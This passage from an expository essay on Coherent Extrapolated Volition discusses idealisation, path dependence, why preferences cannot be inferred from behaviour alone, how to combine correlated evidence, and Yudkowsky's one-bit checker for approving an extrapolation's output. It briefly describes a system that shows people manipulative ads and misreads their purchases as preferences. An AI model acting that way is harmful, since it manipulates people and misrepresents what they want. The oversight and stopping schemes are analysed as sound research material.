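- The facts. An idealisation could simply give people full information. But facts do not determine how someone should weigh conflicting values, and the order in which they learn the facts may matter.
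- The person's present views about how to reflect. These may conflict, or vary with the weather and what the person had for breakfast. Treating them as final also means that nobody could ever be mistaken about how to reflect.
- The views the person would hold after being idealised. This is circular, since it requires an idealisation to choose the idealisation. Almost any process can also produce someone who approves of it, and brainwashing is especially good at this.

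Extrapolation also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of someone think for a thousand years, one can still ask what a hundred copies would conclude after a million. Carlsmith concludes that people must ultimately choose which of their hypothetical selves to trust, and that they can treat those selves as advisers without being bound by their advice.

If he is right, the question of what people would want after a full extrapolation may not have a single answer, in which case no proxy could track one. A claim about the permissive law would then be incomplete until its supporters specified which idealisations they meant. Researchers can handle this much as they handle disputed aggregation rules, by listing the plausible procedures in advance and checking whether a result holds under all of them.

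Many claims might pass that check. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealised selves would try to eat as many bricks as possible, however much they disagreed about other things. The claim that people would reject being turned into paperclips is similar. Claims that people would choose a particular positive goal are much more likely to depend on the extrapolation procedure, which is another reason to be cautious about them.

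### Treating the disagreement as a measurement

A defender of CEV can reasonably reply that path dependence would make CEV act on fewer matters, but would not make it act wrongly. If different paths lead to different answers, the disagreement is a measure of spread. Under the 2004 proposal, an AI should respond to spread by leaving options open where humanity's future views are unpredictable. A young AI that finds too much chaos should leave the question pending and consult a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

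Researchers can measure part of this spread by randomly assigning participants to hear the arguments in different orders. Suppose that 36% accept the permissive law when they hear the case for owners first, and 24% when they hear about suffering first. The order must affect the answers of at least 12% of people. It could affect as many as 60%, if everyone who would accept the law in one order would reject it in the other. No experiment can observe the exact figure, because nobody can hear the arguments for the first time in both orders. Comparing very similar people who heard different orders would narrow the range.

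Combining the two orders with the chain would be more informative still. If the gap between them falls from 12 points after ten minutes to five after a weekend and two after a year, the order probably matters only at the beginning. If the gap stays at 12 or grows, more time is not reducing the effect of order. Either result is possible. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person could increase spread or reduce it. For example, someone who cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

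This reply does not fully answer Carlsmith. Spread depends on probabilities, which require some way of weighting the paths. Equal weights are reasonable for the order in which someone hears arguments, since chance might determine that, but chance does not determine whether calm, solitary thought is a better ideal than passionate debate. If 20% accept the law after solitary thought and 60% after debate, the average of 40% reflects only the decision to weight the two procedures equally. Researchers should report both figures so that readers can see the disagreement.

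### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even if all paths led to the same answer, interpreting it would require an assumption about people's rationality. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that nobody can work out what a person wants from their behaviour alone.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* says how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy *π*, which is everything the person would do in every situation:

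*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer can learn *π* but needs *R*. The first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof is short: take a planner that produces *π* whatever the person wants. If Ben always takes onions over pineapple, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- He prefers onions and chooses what he prefers.
- He prefers pineapple and always chooses what he likes less.
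- He has no preference and chooses onions out of habit.

Watching Ben for longer does not help, because we can extend each explanation to predict everything he would ever do. An AI's regret for a reward function is the value it loses by not choosing the best policy for that function. Whatever the AI does to help Ben, there is some reward function, consistent with his behaviour, for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

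Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. A sensible account of what Ben wants is therefore about as simple as one in which he wants the exact opposite.

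Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. For example, a program can represent people as perfectly rational and as valuing doing exactly what they do. A program for the sensible explanation has to include the details of human error, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture.

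An observer needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people probably value or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. Almost everyone would say that a person who puts down a glass after learning it contains bleach never wanted to drink bleach. But people disagree about harder cases, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did about the lottery tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently.

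### The assumptions behind each proxy

The result applies to every proxy, because answering a question is also behaviour. To interpret a survey, we have to assume that people mostly try to describe their values accurately. For a deliberation experiment, we have to assume that answers given after balanced information deserve more weight than first responses, and the chain of longer reflection requires that assumption at every link. Informed-opinion estimates rely on the assumption that knowledge improves judgement, and would be misleading if learning about politics mainly taught people to rationalise.

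Better prediction does not remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do. A digital twin that matched all of Ben's choices for the rest of his life would still fit all three explanations of why he orders onions.

Looking inside the brain is more promising. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She calls in either case, but someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see which calculation she had made.

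That works only if the observer knows what each part of the algorithm represents. A programmer's labels might make this fairly clear in a computer, but neurons have no labels. Researchers have to decide whether a signal means "wanting" by comparing it with people's choices or reports, and they need a normative assumption to interpret those. Imaging could therefore help researchers choose between explanations, but they would need such an assumption even with perfectly reliable scanners.

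The same ambiguity affects changes of mind. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they really like them. Likewise, if people reject the permissive law after a weekend of discussion, they may have discovered what they wanted all along, or the discussion may have overridden what they wanted. Both accounts fit their answers. The checks on persuasion described earlier help only if we assume that some influences, such as false claims, are illegitimate.

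The evidence is still useful, but a study's conclusion always rests partly on assumptions that its data cannot support. Researchers should state these assumptions and check which ones the conclusion needs. For example, concluding that people do not want to become paperclips requires only very mild assumptions, while concluding that someone's true preference is the one they formed after a year of study requires a strong one. The person's earlier self might reasonably dispute that assumption.

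### Combining two proxies

Two weak proxies that agree should be stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose a deliberation weekend and an informed-opinion estimate both give the result a claim predicts. As before, each has a ratio of 2.85, and the claim starts with a probability of 0.50.

If their failures are independent, the ratios multiply to about 8.1, and the probability rises to 0.89. Now suppose instead that the two proxies either both track the full extrapolation or both fail to, and that when they fail they always err in the same direction. The probability of two positive results is then:

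- if the claim is true, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.686
- if the claim is false, 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206

The combined ratio is only 3.33, which raises the probability to 0.77. The first proxy alone would have raised it to 0.74, so the second adds just three percentage points.

| How the two proxies fail | Combined ratio | A prior of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8.1 | 0.89 |
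| Together, but each errs in its own direction | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| Together and in the same direction | 3.33 | 0.77 |

In the last case, a third positive result would lower the probability slightly, to 0.76. Even proxies that track the extrapolation sometimes make separate errors, so perfect agreement among many of them begins to suggest a shared failure.

Agreement is especially weak evidence when people know which answer sounds decent. In the earlier example, where 90% of failures produce a rejection of the permissive law, one study in which people reject it lowers the probability of Yudkowsky's scenario to 0.32. A second study with the same result lowers it only to 0.30 if it shares the first one's failures. Two studies in which people accept the law would raise it to 0.92.

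Researchers should therefore look for a second proxy with different weaknesses. A weekend's discussion and an informed-opinion estimate make a good pair because their main weaknesses are largely unrelated: persuasive speakers can sway the discussion, and unrecorded traits can bias the estimate. A model trained on the weekend's results would add much less, since it would learn their errors.

Every available method shares one weakness. If people's views about artificial people would reverse after decades of further growth, a weekend, an estimate and a predictive model would all miss it, and would probably all be wrong in the same direction. Combining two good proxies may therefore give a result close to 0.89 for claims at short distance. At long distance, the result should be closer to 0.77, or lower if the guess of 0.6 for the chance that either proxy works at that range was too high.

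### Checking an output without overriding it

Evidence of this kind might one day help people check the output of a real extrapolation. Yudkowsky uses the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to show that both checking and not checking are risky. If the Greeks look at the result before carrying it out, they may be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and replace it with their own values. But they may miss a fault that turns their world into paperclips if they refuse on principle to look.

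Yudkowsky's possible compromise is a single checker who sees the output and can send back only a 1 to proceed or a 0 to stop. The programmers learn nothing else, so they cannot adjust the result to suit themselves. To make sure of this, he suggests that the checker might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. The restriction reduces temptation but makes faults harder to repair, because the programmers would know that something was wrong without knowing what. The output could also endanger the checker, since a simulated future might contain things that can take over the mind of anyone who looks at them.

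The checker would also be a present-day person judging a changed world. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considered it guaranteed that something about even a good future would horrify us, so he wanted a broad-minded checker. Early tests could make the checker's job easier. If a test shows that most people come to accept a shocking practice after a weekend of balanced discussion, the checker should not treat their own shock at it as proof of a fault.

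A conflict between the extrapolation's output and an early test is stronger evidence of a fault when the test is more reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the extrapolation procedure is faulty, and that a faulty procedure is equally likely to agree or disagree with the test. If the test matches a correct extrapolation 74% of the time, a disagreement raises the probability of a fault only to 18%. That might justify rechecking the procedure, but not replacing its answer with the result of a short study. If the test asks about something like whether people want to be turned into paperclips, and would match a correct extrapolation 99% of the time, a disagreement raises the probability of a fault to 85%, and the project should stop.

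A project should therefore write down, before anyone sees the result, which outputs would make it stop. Otherwise, people who dislike an output can find a study that contradicts it.

A team that stops after a failed check must then decide what to do. Simple statistics support Yudkowsky's warning about redefining CEV until it passes. Suppose the team has either a good method of writing definitions, which produces a sound one 80% of the time, or a poor method, which does so 5% of the time. The two are equally likely at the start. The check accepts every sound definition and rejects 90% of unsound ones. For each new attempt, the team uses the same method to write a fresh definition.

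| Attempt on which a definition first passes | Probability that it is sound |
|---|---|
| First | 88% |
| Third | 47% |
| Twelfth | 34% |

The check is equally strict each time, but each failure is further evidence that the team's method is poor. The more definitions fail before one passes, the more likely it is that the passing definition is unsound and the check missed its faults. Repairing a failed definition may be no safer than writing a new one, because the team will fix only the faults that the check found.

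Early tests could be part of the check, but they lose some of their value if the team also uses them to write the definitions, because a procedure adjusted until it matched 30 studies would agree with those studies. The team should hold back some studies, as designers of a predictive model hold back test data, and use those studies only once. It should also decide beforehand how many definitions it will try before concluding that it needs a different method.
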